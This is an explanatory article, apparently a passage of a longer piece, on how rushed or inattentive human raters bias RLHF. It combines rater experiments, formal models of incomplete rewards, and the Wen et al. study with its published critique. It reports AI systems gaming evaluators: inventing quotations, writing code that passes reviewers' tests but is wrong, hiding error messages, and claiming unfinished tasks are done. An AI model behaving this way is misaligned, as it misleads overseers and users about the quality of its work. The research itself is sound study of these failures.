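Developers now also pay specialists to write and grade answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at Surge AI for work in law, medicine and finance, compared with $24 at Volga Partners.

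Some of this work is slow. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), hundreds of people on one project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer good. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

But the same workers may also do more routine rating. One of them, a writer who used the pseudonym Katya, took a job rating chatbot conversations a few days after her previous project suddenly ended. The criteria included tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. She started on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep, because she was afraid this work would vanish too. Nobody has published how accurate ratings made under such conditions are.

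In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon-emission figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. A bonus for good performance didn't reliably make them check more carefully. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they reported an error accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to report it. A rating form that asks for an explanation of every fault could also lead people to accept more errors, because approving the answer is then the quickest way to finish.

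### What raters go by when they don't check

A rater who has no time to check an answer can still notice how long it is, how confident it sounds and how neatly it is formatted. These features can influence the rating even when they have nothing to do with accuracy.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how a confident tone affects the errors people notice. They had language models write answers in more or less assertive styles, then compared the errors that crowd workers marked with those that experts found. The crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. The models are now old, but readers face the same problem with newer ones, since a model can easily write in a confident tone.

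Chatbot Arena normally estimates each model's score from its wins and losses. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the site's operators Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, to estimate how often a model would win if both answers had the same style. Of these features, length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

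The adjustment can't show how many votes went to the wrong answer. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains more useful information, and the formula can't fully separate the two. The formula also corrects only for features someone has thought to count, which do not include a confident tone or a false citation.

### Do raters know what they chose, and why?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when somebody reverses their choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of their choices, a new page showed only the answer they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. But four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected and said they had picked it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap *choice blindness*.

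Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never pointed out any.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| This is not the answer I chose | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either answer | 35.5% |

In one case, the participant had picked a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised the rejected answer for its "specific and accurate information".

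Participants didn't point out 91% of the swaps, but this isn't an error rate for preference labels, because rating platforms don't normally reverse people's choices and many keep both answers on the screen. In about a third of the swaps, participants also seem to have remembered something about their real choice, even though they didn't object. The 21% who defended an answer they had just rejected are stronger evidence of shallow judgement. Vague praise is harder to interpret, because some people may have read carefully but not wanted to write much.

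Wu separately simulated the effect of wrong labels on reward models by reversing a random share of the labels in a training set of 160,800 comparisons. The average margin by which the preferred answer outscored the rejected one halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. But the small model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and 4.5 points with 30%.

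The two results are compatible because random mistakes mostly bring the scores closer together without changing their order. For example, if people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, the standard formula gives A a lead of about 2.2 points. If 16% of the labels are reversed, A wins only about 77% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16), and its lead falls to about 1.2 points.

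Non-random mistakes do more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two scores were closest, the reward models learned almost nothing useful, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps did much less harm. Two answers that look equally good until someone checks them may well be among the close cases. But the simulated error rates do not come from the experiment with human raters, so the simulation can't show how much damage real raters cause.

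### Would they make the same choice again?

Researchers can also test a judgement by asking for it twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers that did or did not use personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

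We would expect roughly 68% from people who have a stable preference but choose the other answer one time in five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The test is very small, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The participants were also judging which answer they personally would like to receive, and people can change their minds about that without having overlooked anything.

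Careless ratings are hard to identify from response times, because a quick choice can mean either that the rater hardly read the answers or that one answer was obviously better. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use the second possibility to train better reward models by treating a rater's faster choices as stronger preferences. Their data came from 227 crowd workers.

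This didn't work, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because the workers also had to answer several other questions about each pair. Agreement between raters was a much better guide to the strength of a preference, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points.

### Tired raters and raters without an opinion

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress and strain may change what raters prefer. These effects should largely cancel out over many labels if raters have bad days at different times, but may shift preferences in the same direction if the raters all work under the same pressure.

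Suppose that rested raters prefer a short, correct answer to a long, faulty one 70% of the time, but tired raters only 40% of the time. If three-quarters of the labels come from tired raters, the correct answer wins 47.5% of the comparisons, and the faulty one gets the higher score. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't help, because it only makes the estimate of 47.5% more precise.

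So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five predictions and a pilot study but have not measured the effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who review harmful content, and much less from people who compare ordinary answers.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Position*, that some labels don't reflect any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and may give a different answer when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters do the same when judging something unfamiliar or morally contested. They accept that many raters have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

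The paper examines part of this argument using two datasets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, so the result depends heavily on whose ratings the developer keeps. The removed raters weren't necessarily wrong, since removing almost any group will change some close votes.

The objection probably applies to some factual questions too. A rater with three minutes and no medical training may have no opinion on which of two doses is correct. If the form requires a choice, the rater has to base it on something else, such as which answer reads better.

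### What careful labels cost

Some projects do collect slow judgements. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) needed reliable verdicts on whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer or phone. An agent may report that it has finished when it has failed, so its final message alone can easily mislead a reader.

Three people independently examined each run, which could last up to 100 steps. They had to read every screenshot, action and piece of the agent's reasoning, and fail any run in which the agent gave the right answer without obtaining or verifying it on the device. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided.

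The work took roughly 800 hours for the 1,019 runs in the final test, or about 47 minutes per run. Each of the three readers therefore had at most about a quarter of an hour per run, since the total also includes senior review and runs that the researchers later discarded. This is several times as long as Google's raters reportedly had, but still not enough for an exhaustive investigation. The readers also disagreed fairly often. Most of the runs in a set of 284 especially hard ones had divided them, so they must have split on at least one run in seven.

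Sun and colleagues used these labels only to test AI judges. To train their own, they put together nearly 100,000 judgements without any new human labelling. At the pace people labelled the test set, that many would have taken about 78,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work for one person.

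## How does a reviewer's time limit decide which errors training removes?

When reviewers have limited time, training strongly discourages errors they find quickly and only weakly discourages errors that take longer to find. It may even reward the second kind if making more of them helps an AI system avoid the first. The simple model below uses invented numbers to show how this could happen, so it is not evidence about any real AI system.

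### What a one-minute look finds

Suppose a reviewer glances at one part of an output after another, and each five-second glance has a 4% chance of revealing a certain error. After twelve glances, or one minute, the chance of having found the error is 1 − 0.96¹², or about 39%. If we treat the search as continuous, the chance of finding an error within time t is

1 − e^(−t/s)

where s is the error's search time, the average time the reviewer needs to find it.

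Kee's *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models* (2017) traces this formula to 1960 work on visual search. According to *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), the formula also roughly describes how trained soldiers find military targets in rural scenes. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) proposes a similar exponential curve for software faults. None of this work tested people who rate AI outputs.

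A reviewer who looks for one minute would find 99.8% of errors with a search time of 10 seconds, 39% of those with a search time of 2 minutes, and 5% of those with a search time of 20 minutes.

The formula assumes that the reviewer searches at random and may look at the same place twice. A perfectly systematic reviewer with the same average search times would find 100%, 25% and 2.5% of the three kinds of error in one minute. The exact figures depend on how people search, but the large differences between them do not.

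### Removed, left alone or rewarded

Suppose training rewards the model whenever the reviewer approves an output, each faulty output contains one error, and the reviewer rejects an output only after finding its error. If the model stops making an error that appeared in 10% of its outputs, approval rises by almost 10 percentage points for a 10-second error, 3.9 points for a 2-minute error and 0.5 points for a 20-minute error. The model therefore has about a twentieth as much incentive to avoid the 20-minute error as the 10-second one.

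How many errors survive depends on how strong the training is. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Under the standard form of this penalty, if training cuts the odds of an error that reviewers always notice by a factor of 100, it cuts the odds of an error they notice with probability p by a factor of 100^p. If a 10-second error, a 2-minute error and a 20-minute error each appeared in 10% of outputs before training, they would appear in about 0.1%, 1.8% and 8.2% afterwards.

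Training rewards an error only when it comes with another change that raises approval. Suppose that 20 of every 100 outputs contain a 10-second error and 10 contain a 20-minute error. The model then adopts a more polished style that avoids some visible slips but includes more claims that are hard to check, so that 10 outputs contain a 10-second error and 25 contain a 20-minute error. The share of correct outputs falls from 70% to 65%, but the one-minute reviewer's approval rate rises from about 80% to 89%, so training favours the new style.

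The false approval rate has also risen, from 32% to 68%, although the reviewer is just as careful as before. A rate measured before training can therefore be far below the rate after training.

The table shows what happens if the reviewer has more time.

| Time per output | 10-second errors found | 2-minute errors found | 20-minute errors found | Change in approval after the new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
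| 1 minute | 99.8% | 39% | 5% | +9.2 points |
| 3 minutes | 100% | 78% | 14% | +7.9 points |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 99% | 39% | +4.1 points |
| 22 minutes | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0 |
| 60 minutes | 100% | 100% | 95% | −4.3 points |

The new style stops scoring higher when the reviewer has about 22 minutes, enough to find 10 of the 15 added errors and cancel the 10 points gained on the visible slips. Some of Google's contract raters reportedly had three to five minutes, which would be far too little time to find that many errors in this example.

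Longer reviews make harmful trades harder, but they don't rule them out. When a reviewer spends one minute on each output, a change can add as many as twenty 20-minute errors for each 10-second error it removes and still gain approval. That limit falls to about 2.5 with ten minutes and about 1.05 with an hour.

More time also helps only if the reviewer can recognise the error. *What probability distribution describes search?* multiplies the formula by a ceiling, because soldiers often fail to find a target even with unlimited time. If a reviewer lacks the expertise to recognise more than 60% of the 20-minute errors, at most 9 of the 15 added errors count against the new style, so it gains approval however long the review lasts.

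### The trade-off behind the reversal

This reversal is possible only because the model makes more 20-minute errors in order to make fewer 10-second ones. If it could avoid the 10-second errors without affecting the others, approval and quality would rise together.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores. These teachers may work harder on basic skills and spend less time encouraging curiosity or creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

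In their clearest result, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the contractor must divide a single supply of effort between the two, the best contract pays a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort away from the details. The result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. An AI model receives no wage, so the nearest equivalent is probably to train it less strongly on the quick ratings.

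*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) brought this line of thought to AI, arguing that incomplete rewards are a fundamental problem and not just poor engineering. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. They assume that an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and that the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into the unevaluated aspects, and that it usually puts in less.

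For example, suppose two aspects matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the agent's behaviour depends half on the evaluation and half on what the developer really wants, it spends 80% of its effort on the covered aspect and 20% on the other, instead of 50% on each.

Wang and Huang call reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its developer wanted, a "structural inevitability". But their proof compares the trained agent with an ideal one, not with the same agent before training. An agent could improve in every aspect of quality during training and still fall short of the ideal. The proof also assumes that effort on one aspect never improves another.

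*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a reward that counts only some of several valuable attributes, all of which compete for limited resources. If the optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent on that attribute could raise the reward if spent elsewhere.

One example is a website that chooses what to show its users. The goal is to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero, optimisation leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. When the website starts with plenty of variety and well-being,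 optimisation first increases the true total and only later reduces it. Early improvements therefore don't show that a reward is safe to optimise further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the outcome can become arbitrarily bad under certain conditions. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and extreme trades between attributes must eventually stop being worthwhile. A time limit is usually less drastic than omitting an attribute, because a one-minute reviewer still finds 5% of the 20-minute errors. This gives the model some incentive to avoid them, although in the example that incentive was too weak to matter.

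They suggest two remedies. The developer can prevent the system from changing attributes that the reward omits, which is difficult without a complete list of them, or can update the reward regularly so that it always covers what currently matters most. The second remedy would mean that reviewers look for different errors as the model changes.

### When reviewers see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues, who described the software assistant that hid its error messages, study evaluators who lack information rather than time. They prove that training on these evaluators' judgements can go wrong in two ways.

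One is *deceptive inflation*, in which the model's behaviour looks better than the alternative and evaluators overestimate it by more. The polished style is an example, because the one-minute reviewer overestimated the share of correct outputs by about 10 points before the change and 24 after. The definition doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

The other is *overjustification*, in which evaluators underestimate the model less than before, but its work is less valuable because it puts too much effort into making a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

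Suppose training finds the behaviour that looks best to evaluators, and this is not the behaviour that is actually best. The behaviour it finds has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so the gap between apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so evaluators must either overestimate the model more or underestimate it less. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. A hurried reviewer may find an error one day and miss it the next, so the theorem applies only approximately to reviewers with limited time.

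Suspicious evaluators can prevent some of this. In the example of the hidden error messages, training no longer rewards hiding them if the evaluator thinks a silent log is likely enough to mean a failure. In another example, however, the log is also silent after a successful installation. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, the model learns to produce a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want. Telling hurried reviewers to distrust every short answer could similarly encourage padding.

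Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the learning process by giving it an exact description of what the evaluator saw and believed, which nobody has for a real reviewer. In simulations, the correction led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to identify the right behaviour.

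### Do missed errors only add noise?

One objection is that a careless reviewer makes the reward noisier but doesn't change what it favours. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) supports this with a mathematical analysis of training with unreliable rewards. The checker's mistakes slow training but don't reverse its direction unless the checker approves wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

This test doesn't apply to the one-minute reviewer, who seems to pass it by approving every correct output and, after the change of style, 68% of the wrong ones. The analysis assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely to be approved, but the reviewer approves far more outputs with 20-minute errors than with 10-second ones. These uneven misses cause the reversal. If the reviewer had missed 32% of all errors regardless of kind, the change of style would have reduced approval by 3.4 points.

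Experiments with automatic checkers give similar results. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to exploit may ruin it. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the highest score on programming tests was 0.892 when the checker approved 5% of bad solutions and rejected 5% of good ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. But random errors are not always harmless. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions.

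Exploitable errors did much more damage. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly approved answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker solved only 0.6% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. A similar loophole that worked only half the time did not have this effect, because using it gave too little advantage. A model also has to use a loophole by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

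The objection therefore holds only when reviewers' misses are unrelated to anything the model can control, including whether it makes the kind of error that reviewers notice.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some of a reward model's wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few even help. Its measures of reward model quality account for this and usually predict the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, but they can still be weak predictors.

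### Can a reward model learn from the few who notice?

A reward model combines the judgements of many people, so it might learn to penalise an error that only 5% of them notice. If the other 95% choose at random, the answer without the error wins about 52.5% of comparisons. With enough labels, this small lead is detectable.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a formula for the minimum number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better. With reviewers who have one minute and a 5% chance of choosing the wrong answer, it takes at least 1 label if the error takes 10 seconds to find, 5 if it takes 2 minutes, and 340 if it takes 20 minutes. A reward model can combine evidence from many different answers with the same kind of error only if it can recognise what they have in common.

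As in the example of the tired raters, more labels don't help if raters prefer the faulty answer overall. When 5% of raters notice the error, this happens if more than 52.6% of the others prefer the faulty answer, and a slightly more confident tone could be enough to make them do so. The few who notice can therefore correct the reward model if the other raters are nearly indifferent, or if the developer knows whose judgements to trust.

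Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close", where two answers are equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden", where reviewers can't see an important difference. Reviewers may split evenly in either case, so collecting more votes of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most voters are right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. Voters prefer A to each of the others 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. If each pair receives the same number of votes, the standard reward model gives B a score of about 1.1, A about 1.0 and C zero. B's large victory over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. If attention were equally weak for every pair, the scores would be closer together but in the right order.

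Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena. If a single score per AI model could explain the votes, model A's lead over model C would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, where a lead is the logarithm of the odds of winning. About 4.2% of the variation did not fit this pattern, compared with the 2.5% expected on average from chance alone. The excess was statistically significant and seemed largest for programming questions, where careful checking probably matters more. But it was small, and it could also arise because different people asked different questions and had different tastes.

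### Do careful habits spread?

Training on obvious errors could also reduce hidden ones. A programmer who starts running code before submitting it will catch some bugs a reviewer would notice and others a reviewer would miss. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, rewarding good results in basic skills likewise becomes more attractive if teaching those skills makes it easier to teach advanced thinking, even though nobody measures the advanced thinking.

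In the worked example, the reviewer would still prefer the polished style to the old one. But suppose the model also tries a third style during training, in which it checks its work and cuts the 10-second errors from 20% to 10% of outputs and the 20-minute errors from 10% to 5%. This raises approval by 10.2 points, one point more than the polished style does, and increases the share of correct outputs by 15 points. Training then favors careful work if the model can learn it about as easily as the polished style. If checking is harder to learn, and in practice cuts each kind of error by only 5 points, it raises approval by only 5.2 points and training favors the polished style.

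Careful habits are most likely to spread when the same habit prevents both kinds of error and the model can't tell which outputs will get a thorough check. They are less likely to spread when the model can improve the parts reviewers look at without improving the rest. Finding out how often each of these happens in real training requires experiments such as the one by Wen and colleagues.

### Automatic tests have fixed coverage

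A test suite used as a reward isn't limited by attention, but it checks only the cases that somebody included. If a suite for the leap-year function tests only 2023, 2024 and 2000, the one-line function that is wrong about 1900 will pass every time, whereas a hurried reviewer has a small chance of noticing the error.

This makes the possible trades more extreme. A one-minute reviewer would accept at most 20 extra 20-minute errors for each 10-second error removed. With tests, removing one error inside their coverage would outweigh any number of added errors outside it. A model can also exploit a loophole in fixed tests every time, whereas a human reviewer might notice the exploit on the next attempt.

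Gupta and Joshi report that some widely used tests miss errors. When researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, the measured success rates of AI models fell by as much as 19% to 29%. The original tests of another benchmark, MBPP, approved 15.3% of the solutions that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those examined were actually wrong.

In one study, training on weak programming tests raised the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2. The training score overstated progress, but the errors the tests missed apparently did little harm to the model. In another study, the reward encouraged errors. Models had to find a general rule for sorting examples into groups, but the checker tested only whether they sorted the given examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the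 answers instead of finding a rule.

Developers can partly correct a reward if they know how often the checker errs. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) did this for AI agents that operate computers, and the corrected reward produced better results than the raw one. But an average error rate does not show which failures the checker misses. The paper suggests estimating a separate rate for each kind of task or application, and warns that evaluators that judge screenshots may still mistake superficial signs of success for actual success.

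## Has training on quick human judgements been shown to produce hidden errors?

This has been shown only in part. In one experiment, people approved many more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before, although the model had hardly become more accurate. Critics later showed that half of the experiment gave the model little chance of learning the right answers. Nobody seems to have tested the question directly by training the same model on judgements made under different time limits.

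### People judged the same model before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions from QuALITY, the reading test with questions that are hard to answer by skimming. It had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then write an argument for its choice. In the second, it solved programming puzzles from APPS. The puzzles have an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its puzzle.

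For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they observed how their reviewers worked. The reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This substitute had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between reviewers.

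Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The freelancers could look at the story, and the students could run the program on their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | False approval rate, before and after | All wrong verdicts, before and after |
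|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first case, the reviewers were wrong more than half the time once the model had been trained.

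A general rise in approval can't explain the higher false approval rate in the reading results. About half of the reading answers were wrong, so approving more of everything would have produced roughly as many new correct verdicts as new mistakes. Instead, the reviewers made more mistakes overall. This argument is weaker for programming, where most of the programs were wrong.

The reviewers did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on answers to the reading questions before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading reviewers under the two rewards, and for 90% of the programming reviewers. With only ten programming reviewers, though, that last result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance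 (p = 0.049).

### The errors became harder to see

The model invented evidence for its reading answers both before and after training. The evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer before training, and became more convincing afterwards. On a question about moving money into open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a reviewer agreed with it because of the statistics.

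Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end, which reviewers noticed. The trained model defended the same wrong answer throughout, or made a mistake about cause and effect that was harder to spot.

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, some passed every test the reviewer tried, usually three to five, but still failed most of the tests in APPS. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% but failed the reviewer's first test. The trained model's code was also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so reviewers relied more on tests and less on reading the code.

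In one puzzle, people queue for a cinema ticket that costs 25 roubles, and the program has to decide whether the clerk can always give change. The untrained model's program looked two places back in the queue even when nobody stood there. Reviewers easily found this familiar kind of error. The trained model's program avoided that error but was still wrong, and it passed all five of the reviewer's tests.

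Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although it worked almost perfectly on a different model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What the time limits can and cannot show

The three- and ten-minute limits applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to those whose judgements were used in training. The people who judged arguments for training had no time limit, Chatbot Arena voters set their own pace, and the programming reward came from automatic tests. Only the Chatbot Arena votes were quick human judgements in the ordinary sense, and Wen and colleagues did not compare them with slower ones.

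The researchers compared their rewards with a perfect one by training further models with a reward for true correctness. People then judged the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, and the false approval rate rose much less than under the original rewards. On reading questions, the model learned to choose better answers but not to argue for them well, so reviewers often said they were unsure.

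The programming half of this comparison comes closest to varying how carefully somebody checks the work. One model had to pass two easy tests and the other had to pass all the tests, and people found the first model's errors harder to spot. This supports the idea that training on a shallow check produces errors that other shallow checks miss. But reviewers with more time do more than run extra tests, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of giving them longer.

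### The model could not see most of the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found two serious problems with the reading task.

The first was that the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. This input isn't enough to check whether a quotation is real or an answer fits the plot, so a reward model can only reward arguments that sound right.

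The second was that the model in training saw only the beginning of each story, because the code cut the text after about 360 words, roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the questions. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Training gave it little incentive to do otherwise, since it usually couldn't work out the answer and got no reliable reward for being right.

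They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose during training from about 49% to 72%. In their repeat of the original set-up, accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward rose.

To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the full story explains most of the gain in accuracy. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so either the newer model or the new instructions had removed that part of the problem. They lacked the computing power to find out which.

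The new instructions may have mattered a great deal. They described an automatic check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Invented quotations were among the most effective errors in the original experiment, and this check would make them obvious.

### How much of the original result survives?

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, and they did not ask people to judge the answers. Their result shows that training can make the model much more accurate when it has the information it needs, but not whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

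Training could slightly reduce the number of errors that people miss while making them worse at noticing the errors that remain. Suppose that the model's accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, but the false approval rate also rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. The share of all answers that are both wrong and approved then falls from about 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702).

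The critics also count a model as exploiting the reward only if its reward rises while its accuracy falls. This definition excludes a model that becomes more persuasive without becoming less accurate, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. A person with little time can't check every answer against a long text, so a judge without the text represents one with no time to read it. They add that many developers have to shorten texts because they lack computing power. They also point out that they never instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone.

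The comparison with a hurried judge is partly fair. The average story is about 3,750 words long, so a person who reads 250 words a minute gets through a fifth of it in three minutes. The reviewers in the experiment had the story in front of them and still approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, so having the text evidently made little difference to many of them.

But a hurried judge who has the text would sometimes catch a model inventing quotations, which the reward model, lacking the text, could never do. Searching for a quoted sentence takes a few seconds, and even the hurried readers in QuALITY answered many questions correctly. In terms of the earlier worked example, a hurried reviewer finds perhaps 5% of the slow errors, and this reward model finds none.

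The reply is much less convincing about the shortened stories that the model itself received. Reviewers' lack of time doesn't justify shortening the model's text, and developers who want useful answers about a document normally give the model the whole document. In the worked example, training could favour careful work if the model was able to learn it. Here the model mostly couldn't learn to work more carefully, so it could earn more approval only by arguing better.

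Chandna and colleagues also say that the paper never mentions these parts of the set-up. The paper's list of training data does show that the task-specific reward model received no story, but the main text doesn't explain why. Neither the list nor the main text mentions that the stories were cut short.

The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the puzzle descriptions were cut off, and programs were limited to 384 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Both limits could have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But the reward came from running the programs, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, though they did not re-run this part. The result is now the best evidence from the experiment, although it comes from ten reviewers and one small model.

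### Sometimes training removes the slower errors

An older experiment had a different outcome. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to answer questions from a few supplied passages. Workers spent about six minutes per question comparing four answers, and the researchers trained the model on these preferences. The same group of workers then marked the errors in answers to 200 new questions.

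Training greatly reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. One might expect the reverse, because a reader can notice repetition without opening the source passages but has to check them to find a false fact.

The factual errors in this task were probably not well hidden, though. The answers were short, the workers had the right passages in front of them, and more than 80% of the factual errors were in the part that directly answered the question, which workers were likely to check first. The model may have included more irrelevant material because it copied more from the passages, which made its answers more accurate and complete but less focused.

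Wu and colleagues also tried more detailed feedback. Workers marked the errors in a single answer, which again took about six minutes, and the researchers trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. A language model trained with all three reward models made fewer errors of every kind than one trained with ordinary preference training.

They then left out one reward model at a time to test what happens to a type of error when the reward doesn't measure it. Without the reward for factual accuracy, the share of sentences that seemed free of factual errors fell from 73.5% before this stage of training to 64.0%. With all three rewards, it was 82.5%. The score for relevance rose from 51.4% to 71.6% when the accuracy reward was left out. The model answered more directly, used the passages less and made up more facts.

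In this case, training made the ignored errors more common, as the formal models of incomplete rewards predict. However, the scores came from the reward models themselves, which were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. Leaving out a type of error completely is also more drastic than giving a reviewer too little time to find most examples of it.

### Experiments with weak automatic graders

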